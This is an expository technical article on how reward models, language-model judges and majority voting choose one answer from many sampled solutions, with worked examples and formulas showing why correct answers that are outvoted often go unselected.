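# Reward models and language-model judges as selectors among sampled solutions: how they fail on outvoted correct answers

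## How one answer is chosen from many sampled solutions

A language model can attempt the same question many times, and its attempts will often end in different answers, so returning a single answer requires a rule for choosing one. The rule that takes the least compute is to return the most frequent answer. Other rules use a second model, either a reward model, which gives each solution a numerical score, or a language-model judge, which reads solutions and writes a verdict on them. These learned selectors can help most when the model reached the correct answer in some attempts but reached one particular wrong answer more often, because counting then returns the wrong answer. They also make mistakes of their own, including rejecting correct answers that counting would have returned.

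### Sampling, extraction and grouping

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token; higher values raise the chance of drawing unlikely ones. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge early, in their choice of method or in a piece of arithmetic, and reach different results.

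On questions that need several steps, the model normally writes out its working before the answer, a format called chain of thought. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a 6-billion-parameter model on it. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. A sampled solution is one complete chain with its final answer, and the sampled solutions for one question make up a pool.

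Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions per question and returned the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single solution generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. They called the method self-consistency. It is also known as majority vote, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. They hypothesized that correct solutions would reach the same answer even when their reasoning differed, while faulty solutions would go wrong in different ways and reach different answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rationale. The gain on GSM8K suggests that this often holds, but it isn't guaranteed for any given question, because faulty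 solutions can also agree when a problem's wording invites one particular misreading.

A program must find the final answer in each solution before it can count votes. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to finish with "The answer is" and took the first number after that phrase. The program must then decide which answers are the same. Exact matching works for GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number, but it would treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses this example to show the limits of rule-based checking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes three ways of comparing a model's answer with a reference: exact match, a program called Math-Verify that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and a language model that replies yes or no. The same tools can compare two sampled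 answers with each other. Poor grouping can make a correct answer lose. If half the correct solutions write 0.5 and the other half 1/2, a program that fails to merge them splits the correct answer's votes in two. The program also needs rules for ties and unusable answers. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) settles ties in favour of the answer that appeared first, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives no vote to a solution without a usable answer.

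### Choosing by count, by score, or by both

Majority vote ignores the reasoning in the sampled solutions and counts only their final answers. In best-of-N, a scorer rates each of N solutions separately, and the rule returns the one with the highest score, however many others share its answer. To build such a scorer, Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems for only two passes, because longer training made its solutions too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter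 model that answered once.

A score-weighted vote uses both kinds of information. Each solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score, and the answer with the largest total wins. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, write the rule as

f* = the answer f that maximises the sum of s(y) over all solutions y that end in f,

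where s(y) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y is correct. From the solutions that end in f* they then return the one with the highest score. With 96 samples per question, this cut the final-answer error by only about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored solution directly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried a weighted vote with a stronger reward model and saw no noticeable improvement. Both forms are still in use: the pseudocode in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) offers them as alternatives named Max and Sum.

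Cobbe and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the verifier ranks the sampled solutions and only the highest-ranked ones vote. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 samples, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

One could also average the scores within each answer, so that an answer gains nothing from being frequent. Wang and colleagues tested such an average, using the generator's own probabilities for its text, adjusted for length, instead of a trained reward model's scores. On GSM8K, choosing the answer with the largest sum gave 74.1% accuracy, while choosing the one with the largest average gave 22.1%. The weights were nearly equal across solutions, so summing them was almost a plain vote, while averaging them removed the count and left the choice to tiny differences. Averaging should work better with a reward model whose scores are more informative,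 but this result suggests that ignoring the count discards a lot of information.

### Reward models and judges

The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues is an outcome reward model, so its training labels depend only on whether the final answer is right. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is therefore labeled correct. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps. To get these labels, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

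Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and changing one of them to 0.30 lowers the product to 0.25. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a harder collection of mathematics problems. This was well ahead of the vote, while their outcome reward model did only slightly better than the vote. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison on matched data.

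On GSM8K, the choice of labels mattered far less. Uesato and colleagues report final-answer errors of 14.8% with outcome labels and 14.1% with process labels. They also found that the scores of outcome-trained models agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train them. So "outcome" and "process" describe the labels a reward model was trained on, and may be a poor guide to which features of a solution affect its score.

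Both kinds usually produce the number directly. A generative judge first writes an assessment and then gives a verdict, on one solution, a pair or a whole list. When judging one solution, it can work through the steps in writing before deciding whether the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge in this format and rewards it only for a correct verdict on the outcome. The argument is that a judge that checks the steps properly will get more verdicts right, so training on outcomes also strengthens step-checking. V and colleagues describe generative verifiers whose score comes from the probability that the model gives to its verdict. Such a judge can replace a reward model in best-of-N or in a weighted vote.

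Judging pairs calls for a schedule of matches. In the knockout of Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, the software pairs N solutions at random, asks the judge K times about each pair, and sends the solution with more wins to the next round until one is left. Their league version instead gives every solution K random opponents and returns the one with the highest average win rate. For the knockout they prove a bound:

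P(wrong final answer) ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

Here p is the probability that one sampled solution is correct, and q is the probability that the judge picks the correct solution when comparing it with an incorrect one. The first term is the risk that no correct solution entered the tournament. The second bounds the risk that a correct one entered but lost a match. With p = 0.25, N = 8, q = 0.7 and K = 50, the terms are about 0.10 and 0.05. More samples shrink the first term. More comparisons shrink the second only if q exceeds one half for every pair of correct and incorrect solutions that the question can produce. Chen and colleagues concede that this assumption is restrictive. A single wrong solution that the judge regularly ranks above a correct one breaks it, and repeating the comparison then makes the wrong result more likely.

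For list judging, the software puts the pool into one prompt and the judge returns a ranking. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, in some tests with eight solutions of which two are correct. The judge receives the anonymous written reasoning without the final answers, so it can't count answers directly, although it may still be able to tell which conclusion is common from reading eight arguments side by side.

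### A pool of eight

In this example, the correct answer to a question is 18, and a reward model has scored eight sampled solutions between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented but not extreme.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Highest | Sum | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 0.80, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.51 | 0.702 |
| 18 (correct) | 2 | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0.735 |
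| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

The vote returns 12, which has five solutions, against two for 18 and one for a third answer. Best-of-N also returns 12, because its highest-scored solution, at 0.80, gives that answer. The score-weighted vote returns 12 as well, with a total of 3.51 against 1.47 for 18, and so does a vote among the three or five best-scored solutions. Only choosing the answer with the highest mean score returns 18, whose mean is 0.735 against 0.702 for 12.

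The scorer in this example does better than chance, giving the correct solution the higher score in eight of the twelve possible pairings of a correct solution with a wrong one. Best-of-N still picks a wrong answer, because one of the five solutions that answer 12 scored above everything else. The weighted vote fails mostly because 12 has five solutions and 18 has only two. Even if both correct solutions had received a perfect 1.00, their total would have been 2.00, far below the 3.51 for 12. For 18 to win even then, the five solutions that answer 12 would have to average less than 0.40. A weighted vote can overturn a majority, but when the majority is this large, the scorer must give the popular answer low scores, however high it scores the correct one.

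The mean avoids this by ignoring how many solutions give each answer, but this lets a single high score decide the result. If the only one of the eight solutions to answer 9 had scored 0.79 instead of 0.30, the mean rule would have returned 9.

### Outvoted answers and absent ones

In this pool, 18 is an outvoted correct answer, meaning it is present but less frequent than some wrong answer. Cai and colleagues call this situation a wrong majority. The vote would also have been wrong if all eight solutions had answered 12 or 9, but then no selector could have helped, because a selector can only return an answer that is in the pool. When the correct answer is absent, the remedy is to generate more or better solutions. In experiments by Ma and Zhang with 16 solutions per question, the pool contained the correct answer in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

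Availability and coverage describe how often correct answers appear among the solutions a selector chooses from. Availability is the fraction of a single question's sampled solutions that are correct, here two out of eight, or 25%. Ji and colleagues measure it over all the valid solutions they collected for a question, which may be more than the judge receives at once. Coverage is the fraction of questions in a set that have at least one correct answer among their sampled solutions, which is the accuracy a perfect selector would reach.

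Coverage depends on the size of the pool. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it for pools of k by generating a larger number N and counting the correct ones, C. The chance that k solutions drawn from the N include at least one correct solution is

1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong ones) / (number of ways to choose k from all N)

and coverage is the average of this over the questions. For the eight solutions above and a pool of three, it is 1 − 20/56, or 64%. Availability is the same 25% on average whatever the size of the pool, while the chance of having at least one correct solution climbs with every draw. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems from MATH, Brown and colleagues saw coverage go from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, a rise that the selection rules they tested hardly shared.

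When an automatic check exists, one correct solution among 250 samples is enough, because the check can identify it. Unit tests can check a program, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with test suites, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Learned selectors matter for questions without such a check, which include most mathematics written in ordinary language.

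Coverage can overstate what a selector could recover. On a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen blind guesses include the correct letter 99% of the time, but a scorer would find no valid reasoning behind a lucky guess. Luck is less likely on GSM8K, where answers are numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them to be valid reasoning. Among problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its samples, they read 15 chains, of which 11 were valid, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. This sample is tiny and the problems are easy, but it suggests that rare correct answers often come with sound arguments, which a good enough scorer could recognise.

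### Rescues and regressions

A selector that departs from the vote can do harm as well as good. Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the majority answer an override. An override that turns a wrong answer into a correct one is a rescue, and one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one is a regression. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing. The effect on accuracy follows by counting:

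change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of questions

In the pool of eight, the mean rule makes a rescue by returning 18. If 12 had been the correct answer, with the same pool and scores, the rule would still have returned 18, and the override would have been a regression. The eight scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a rescue from a regression. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how often each case occurs among the questions where it is used.

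The majority vote is usually right more often than it is wrong, so a selector that corrects most of the fixable wrong votes can still lower accuracy by replacing a small share of the correct ones. Suppose the vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the correct answer is among the samples for 9 of the other 20. A selector that finds the correct answer in 6 of those 9 cases but replaces it with a wrong one on 8 of the 80 lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. To break even, it can replace at most 6 of the 80 correct answers, or 7.5%. If the vote is right 95% of the time and the other proportions stay the same, the limit drops to about 1.6%, because there are fewer wrong votes to correct and more correct answers that could be replaced.

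Lightman and colleagues compared their reward models with the vote on recent exam questions, using 100 solutions to each, and got mixed results. On 45 questions from AP Calculus, an American school exam, the vote scored 80.0% and best-of-N with the outcome reward model scored 68.9%, so regressions outnumbered rescues by five questions. On 84 questions from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions, the vote scored 32.8% and the same reward model scored 49.1%. The process reward model beat the vote on both sets. These accuracy figures give only the difference between rescues and regressions. A deficit of five questions could mean five regressions and no rescues, or twelve regressions and seven rescues. A selector of the second kind would be well worth having if one could tell when to trust it.

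Judging a learned selector therefore requires knowing how many outvoted correct answers it recovers, and under what conditions, as well as how many correct majority answers it rejects.

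## Why an imperfect scorer tends to miss a rare correct answer

A reward model might miss outvoted correct answers because it has learned to prefer common ones, but it can also miss them without that preference. When only a few of the sampled solutions are correct, a scorer must be very accurate for the solution it scores highest to be more likely right than wrong, even if it has no information about how many solutions share an answer.

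Brown and colleagues plotted the share of correct samples for each of their problems from GSM8K and MATH, and found many problems that the model rarely solved. From the same samples, Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average but almost never solves 44 of the 128. If every problem had the same 27% rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them, compared with 61% at the measured rates.

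### More chances at the top score

If a scorer's scores are unrelated to correctness, each of the N solutions is equally likely to receive the top score, so best-of-N returns an answer shared by k solutions with probability k/N. In the earlier pool of eight, it would return 12 with probability 62.5%, the correct 18 with probability 25%, and 9 with probability 12.5%. This is the same as picking one solution at random, so accuracy over a set of questions equals that of a single attempt, however large N is.

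*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests this directly by randomly flipping the verdicts of a perfect checker on 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 samples each from a small base model. With no verdicts flipped, best-of-32 scored 77.2%, which is the coverage, or the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered the score to 53.1%, flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, and flipping half lowered it to 21.1%, close to the 20.9% for a single attempt. Voting scored 45.5% on the same samples, so best-of-32 became worse than voting somewhere between 10% and 30% of verdicts flipped. A checker that looked only at a solution's format scored 21.3%, about the same as flipping half the verdicts.

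Even a scorer that picks at random recovers some outvoted answers. In the pool of eight, it would return the correct answer, 18, one time in four. Recovering outvoted answers is therefore evidence that a scorer can recognise good reasoning only if it recovers more of them than a random pick would.

Now give the scorer some skill. Let the scores of correct solutions follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and those of wrong solutions one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. The difference between a correct and a wrong score has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so a correct solution outscores a wrong one with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Put one correct solution in a pool with seven wrong ones, and best-of-N returns it only if it outscores all seven:

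P(correct solution wins) = ∫ φ(x − 1) · Φ(x)^7 dx ≈ 0.39

where φ is the standard normal density. This is three times the 12.5% of a random pick, but the scorer still chooses wrongly more often than not. The correct solution scores 1.00 on average, while the highest of seven wrong scores averages 1.35. No single wrong solution has an advantage, but with seven draws one of them usually gets a high score by luck.

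The rarer correct solutions are, the higher a solution must score before it is as likely to be right as wrong. In this example, a solution with score y is e^(y − 0.5) times as likely to come from the correct group as from the wrong one, before accounting for the sizes of the groups. If one solution in eight is correct, the odds start at 1 to 7 and y has to reach 2.45, which only 7% of correct solutions do. If one in twenty is correct, y has to reach 3.44, and fewer than 1% of correct solutions score that high.

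Under these assumptions, best-of-N does poorly because correct solutions are rare. It is equally likely to fail whether the seven wrong solutions agree or give seven different answers. A correct answer can be outvoted without being rare, and the same scorer then does much better. It selects a correct solution 61% of the time when two of the eight are correct, and 75% of the time when three are.

The calculation assumes that the eight scores are independent draws, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Solutions with the same wrong answer often contain the same mistake, and a reward model will tend to score them alike. In the extreme case, all seven repeat one argument and receive the same score, so the correct solution has to outscore only one argument, which it does with probability 76%. In real pools, the probability is probably between 39% and 76%. But if the reward model scores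 the shared faulty argument above the correct one, it will do so again in a larger pool. Repeating the choice on random resamples of the pool, as bootstrapped best-of-N does, will not help either.

### The false-positive ceiling

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a cleaner result. Let p be the probability that a sampled solution is correct, a the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong solution (its false-positive rate) and b the probability that it rejects a correct one (its false-negative rate). A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. Write q for the sum of the two, the probability that the verifier accepts a sample at all. If the system returns a random accepted solution, that solution is correct with probability p(1 − b)/q. Among N samples there is at least one accepted solution with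 probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, so

accuracy with N samples = [1 − (1 − q)^N] · p(1 − b) / q

when a pool with no accepted solution counts as a failure. As N grows the bracket tends to 1, which leaves

limit = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit using both error rates. Iyengar proves the formula for finite N, including a version for pools that mix several generators. Accuracy levels off as N grows but never falls.

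When the verifier accepts a solution, the odds that it is correct, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by (1 − b)/a. With both error rates at 10%, this factor is 9. If half the samples are correct, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the limit is 0.90. At p = 0.1 they rise from 1:9 to 1:1, for a limit of 0.50, and at p = 0.05 the limit is 0.32. A verifier with the same error rates on every question can therefore be reliable on easy questions and still select a wrong answer more often than not on hard ones. More sampling soon stops improving accuracy. At p = 0.1, twenty samples already give 49% accuracy, just below the limit, while coverage is 88% and still rising towards 100%.

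Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap accuracy while false negatives only slow its approach to the limit. But false negatives also lower the limit unless the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. With p = 0.1 and a false positive rate a = 0.1, raising the false negative rate b from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.50 to 0.36. They are right that false positives matter more. From the same starting point, removing all false negatives raises the limit only to 0.53, while halving the false positives raises it to 0.67.

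A false-positive rate of 10% may be optimistic for language-model judges. Iyengar analyzed eight judges' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's solutions to 500 MATH problems. A judge drawn at random accepted 93.1% of the correct solutions and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.8. For a question on which a quarter of the samples are correct, the limit would be about 38%. Process reward models can be just as lenient with single steps. Agrawal and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts 95% of correct steps and 69% of incorrect ones on PRMBench, a test of step-checking. They attribute this partly to the training data. In the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73% of the steps count as correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions do.

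The formula holds for one question with fixed p, a and b. Using the average p across several questions gives too high a figure, because the limit rises steeply at small p and then flattens out, so hard questions fall further below that figure than easy ones rise above it. In the experiment with flipped verdicts, the average p was 0.209. For that value the formula gives 70% with a tenth of the verdicts flipped and 38% with three tenths flipped, but the measured accuracies were 53% and 29%.

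A verifier's error rates also depend on the question and on the model that wrote the solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that the rates at which judges accept correct and wrong solutions both vary with the question's difficulty. When the original unit tests of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, serve as the verifier and a larger set of tests determines which programs are correct, the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. At the same threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. This difference vanished once Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct solutions passed.

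Iyengar presents the HumanEval result as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) wrote that weaker models are more prone to false positives. But Iyengar measures the fraction of wrong programs that pass, while the main plots of Stroebl and colleagues show the fraction of passing programs that are right, which also depends on p. Suppose the tests never reject a correct program. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 78% of its passing programs are correct. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is 97%. The weak model's wrong programs pass less often, but it writes so many more of them that they make up a larger share of its passing programs.

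The second fraction limits resampling. A weaker model can't catch up with a strong one, however many samples it draws, if the share of correct programs among those that pass the tests is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found this for many of the models they compared with GPT-4o. They also penalized the system for each wrong program it returned, but not for returning nothing. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even though extra samples carried no penalty.

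This does not contradict the result that accuracy never falls. A question with no accepted solution after many attempts is probably hard, so a late acceptance is more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) estimates how much more likely. If a question first yields an accepted solution at about the Nth sample, its acceptance rate is roughly 1/N, and the expected share of wrong solutions among those accepted is roughly (1 − p)·a·N, where p is the chance that a sampled solution is correct and a is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. A verifier that accepts only 1% of wrong solutions would then be wrong about nearly half the acceptances that first came after fifty attempts. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of false ones rose with the number of attempts needed. A rare correct answer takes many attempts to appear, so it tends to appear when acceptances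 are less reliable.

### Which scores reach the top

Reward models give graded scores, so best-of-N doesn't have to choose at random among everything acceptable. Whether taking the top score is an improvement depends on which solutions get the very highest scores. Iyengar gives an exact expression for continuous scores:

accuracy = N · p · E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Here Y is the score of a random correct solution, and H(y) is the probability that a random solution, right or wrong, scores below y. Any of the N solutions can win, which gives the factor N. The winner must be correct, which gives the factor p, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If scores carry no information about correctness, the expectation is 1/N and the accuracy is p, as in the first example. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and accuracy tends to the share of solutions scoring there that are correct,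 if that share converges. A yes-or-no verifier has only two scores, so the top of its range is everything it accepts, and the limit is the ceiling given above.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats the same choice as a contest between two maxima. If each solution is correct with probability p, a pool of n solutions contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct solutions beats the highest among the wrong ones. For large n, each maximum depends only on the upper tail of its score distribution, where the unusually high scores lie. Accuracy tends to 1 if the tail of the correct scores dominates, to 0 if the tail of the wrong scores dominates, and to a value in between if the two tails are balanced.

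If scores are normally distributed, the probability that the top score comes from the group with the larger standard deviation approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, whatever the means. This is because the highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ lies near μ + σ√(2 ln m), where the term multiplying σ grows with m and μ stays fixed. The means determine which group wins only when the standard deviations are equal. The table continues the earlier example, with exactly one solution in eight correct and the scores of correct solutions having mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

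| Solutions in pool | Correct ones | Accuracy if wrong scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Accuracy if wrong scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 39% | 23% |
| 64 | 8 | 57% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 77% | 3% |

The first scorer improves only slowly with more samples, even though every one of these pools contains a correct answer. With the second, accuracy is barely higher with 64 samples than with a single attempt, and far lower with 1,000. Yet the two scorers perform similarly when comparing a correct solution with an incorrect one, with the first scoring the correct solution higher 76% of the time and the second 71%.

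Accuracy on pairs does determine what happens at the start. If w is the probability that a correct solution outscores a wrong one, going from one sample to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2w − 1), so a second sample helps whenever w is above one half. The tails take over later. A scorer can therefore improve with a few samples and get worse with many, which happens for normal scores when correct solutions have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate where the two maxima cross:

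n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

The subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. With the means above and σc = 1, n* is about 7 for σw = 1.5 and about 3,000 for σw = 1.25. Whether large pools are safe therefore depends on a modest difference in the spread of wrong scores, which would be hard to estimate from a few dozen samples.

This formula leaves out p, which matters when correct answers are rare. Yano and colleagues also give a version that includes the number of solutions in each group, though they found that it made little difference to the results of their stopping rule. With one solution in eight correct and σw = 1.25, this version has no crossing, because the estimated best wrong score is higher than the estimated best correct score at every pool size. So a large n* doesn't mean that best-of-N will return the rare correct answer in smaller pools.

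Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score the samples that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct solutions had the higher mean score throughout, but wrong solutions often had the larger variance, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew. They propose to stop sampling early when the scores suggest such a fall. Because the correct solutions are not yet known, their method fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes the group with the higher mean is correct. This assumption is risky for outvoted answers because it fails on any question where the reward model gives wrong solutions the higher average score. They leave that case to further work.

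The fall is an old observation. In a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2021 of "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" as search widens. Outside reasoning tasks, Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. The tail result adds a condition for when the fall should occur.

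Which condition holds seems to depend on the questions as much as on the scorer. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many verifiers. On the 500 MATH problems, taking the top-scored solution from 4 to 64 samples gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same rule gave about 43%, less than accepting or rejecting with a single judge call.

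The theory assumes independent samples and, for each question, one fixed distribution of correct scores and one of wrong scores. Selection may also come close to the limits of 0 and 1 only in pools far larger than anyone would pay for. The limits apply to rules that pick the top-scoring solution. In theory, the knockout tournament of Chen and colleagues avoids them, because a share s of correct solutions grows in each round to at least s + (2w − 1)(s − s²), where w is now the lowest probability that the judge picks the correct solution in any pairing. Starting from one in eight with w = 0.76, six rounds among 64 solutions would bring the share to 73%, against 57% for best-of-64. But the judge must be more likely than not to pick the correct solution in every pairing, and its errors must be independent from match to match, which they are not if it rates each solution the same way every time.

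### The limit of the vote

Majority voting uses no scorer, but as the number of samples grows, it does worse than an imperfect scorer on outvoted correct answers. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude that accuracy over a set of questions converges to the fraction of questions for which this answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. If the most frequent answer to a question is wrong but the model sometimes produces the correct one, the vote's accuracy on that question falls to 0 while coverage rises to 1.

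The vote's accuracy falls faster with more samples when the wrong answer has a larger lead. Chen and colleagues give the example of a correct answer with probability 45% and a wrong one with 46%. The vote must eventually fail, but it would still be right about 46% of the time with 100 samples and about 15% with 10,000. If the probabilities were instead 25% and 62.5%, the shares in the pool of eight, forty samples would bring the vote's accuracy below 1%.

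Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting on released samples. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem, coverage was 100% and the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the MATH problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most attempts were wrong but gave different wrong answers.

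Voting can beat a fairly good verifier when the correct answer is the most common one. If the correct answer has a 30% share of the samples and no wrong answer has more than 10%, voting accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, while a verifier that rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones levels off at 79%. If the correct answer has a 10% share and a single wrong answer has the other 90%, voting accuracy falls to 0% and the same verifier reaches 50%.

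The convergence argument assumes that the samples are independent and come from one model with fixed settings, and that a single answer is the most frequent. The first assumption looks safe for repeated runs, because Bay and Yearick found that how often the model solved a given problem varied across five separate sessions by little more than chance would produce. Changing the prompt or mixing in a second model changes the probabilities, and may change the answer the vote settles on.

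The modal ceiling limits only selection rules that follow the vote count, though Bay and Yearick write as if it capped all selection. In the table above, the scorer with equal spreads kept improving on a question where the vote could be wrong every time. As they acknowledge, a perfect verifier would raise best-of-N to coverage, while a scorer whose scores follow answer frequency would lower it to the modal ceiling.

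## How reward models score outvoted answers

A reward model receives one solution at a time, so it can't count how many solutions share an answer. It can favour common answers only indirectly, if the features that raise its scores occur more often in solutions with those answers. Averaging several scorers would reduce the noise in the scores, but wouldn't remove a preference that all the scorers share.

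### From labels to a score

An outcome reward model for mathematics usually learns from solutions labelled z = 1 if the final answer is correct and z = 0 if it is not. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual training loss, binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [ z · log r(x, y) + (1 − z) · log(1 − r(x, y)) ]

Here r(x, y) is the score, between 0 and 1, for solution y to question x. The loss pushes r towards the share of correct solutions among those that the model can't tell apart. It has no term for how common an answer is, but frequency still affects the score through the training set. A generator wrote the training solutions, so most of them use its usual methods. If the generator usually fails with a certain method, most examples of that method are labelled 0, and the loss favours a low score for the method. The rare correct solution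 that uses it may therefore score low.

A process reward model can apply the same loss to each partial solution, with r estimating the probability that the steps so far are correct. The step labels may come from people, a language-model judge, or Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. Monte Carlo labels could make the scores favor popular answers, because when the correct answer is outvoted, a model that continues from a correct first step may still usually reach the popular wrong answer. If two of eight completions succeed, a label equal to the success rate gives the correct step only 0.25. Labelling a step correct whenever any completion succeeds avoids this, but it also accepts wrong steps from which a completion happened to recover. *The Lessons of Developing Process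 Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo labels produced worse reward models than labels from a judge or people, which fits this argument but doesn't test it on outvoted answers.

The same work warns that developers who evaluate process reward models only by best-of-N gradually shift towards models that predict outcomes instead of checking steps. Such a model can score an unfamiliar argument without following it to the end.

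### One number from many steps

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores each step by inserting a marker after it and reading the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at that point. Its baseline then ranks solutions by their average step score. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the minimum step score and the last step's score as alternatives to the average, and Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. The choice of how to combine step scores matters for unusual solutions, as three invented examples show.

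| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with one unfamiliar step in the middle | nine at 0.98, one at 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Correct but long | twenty at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wrong and short | eight at 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

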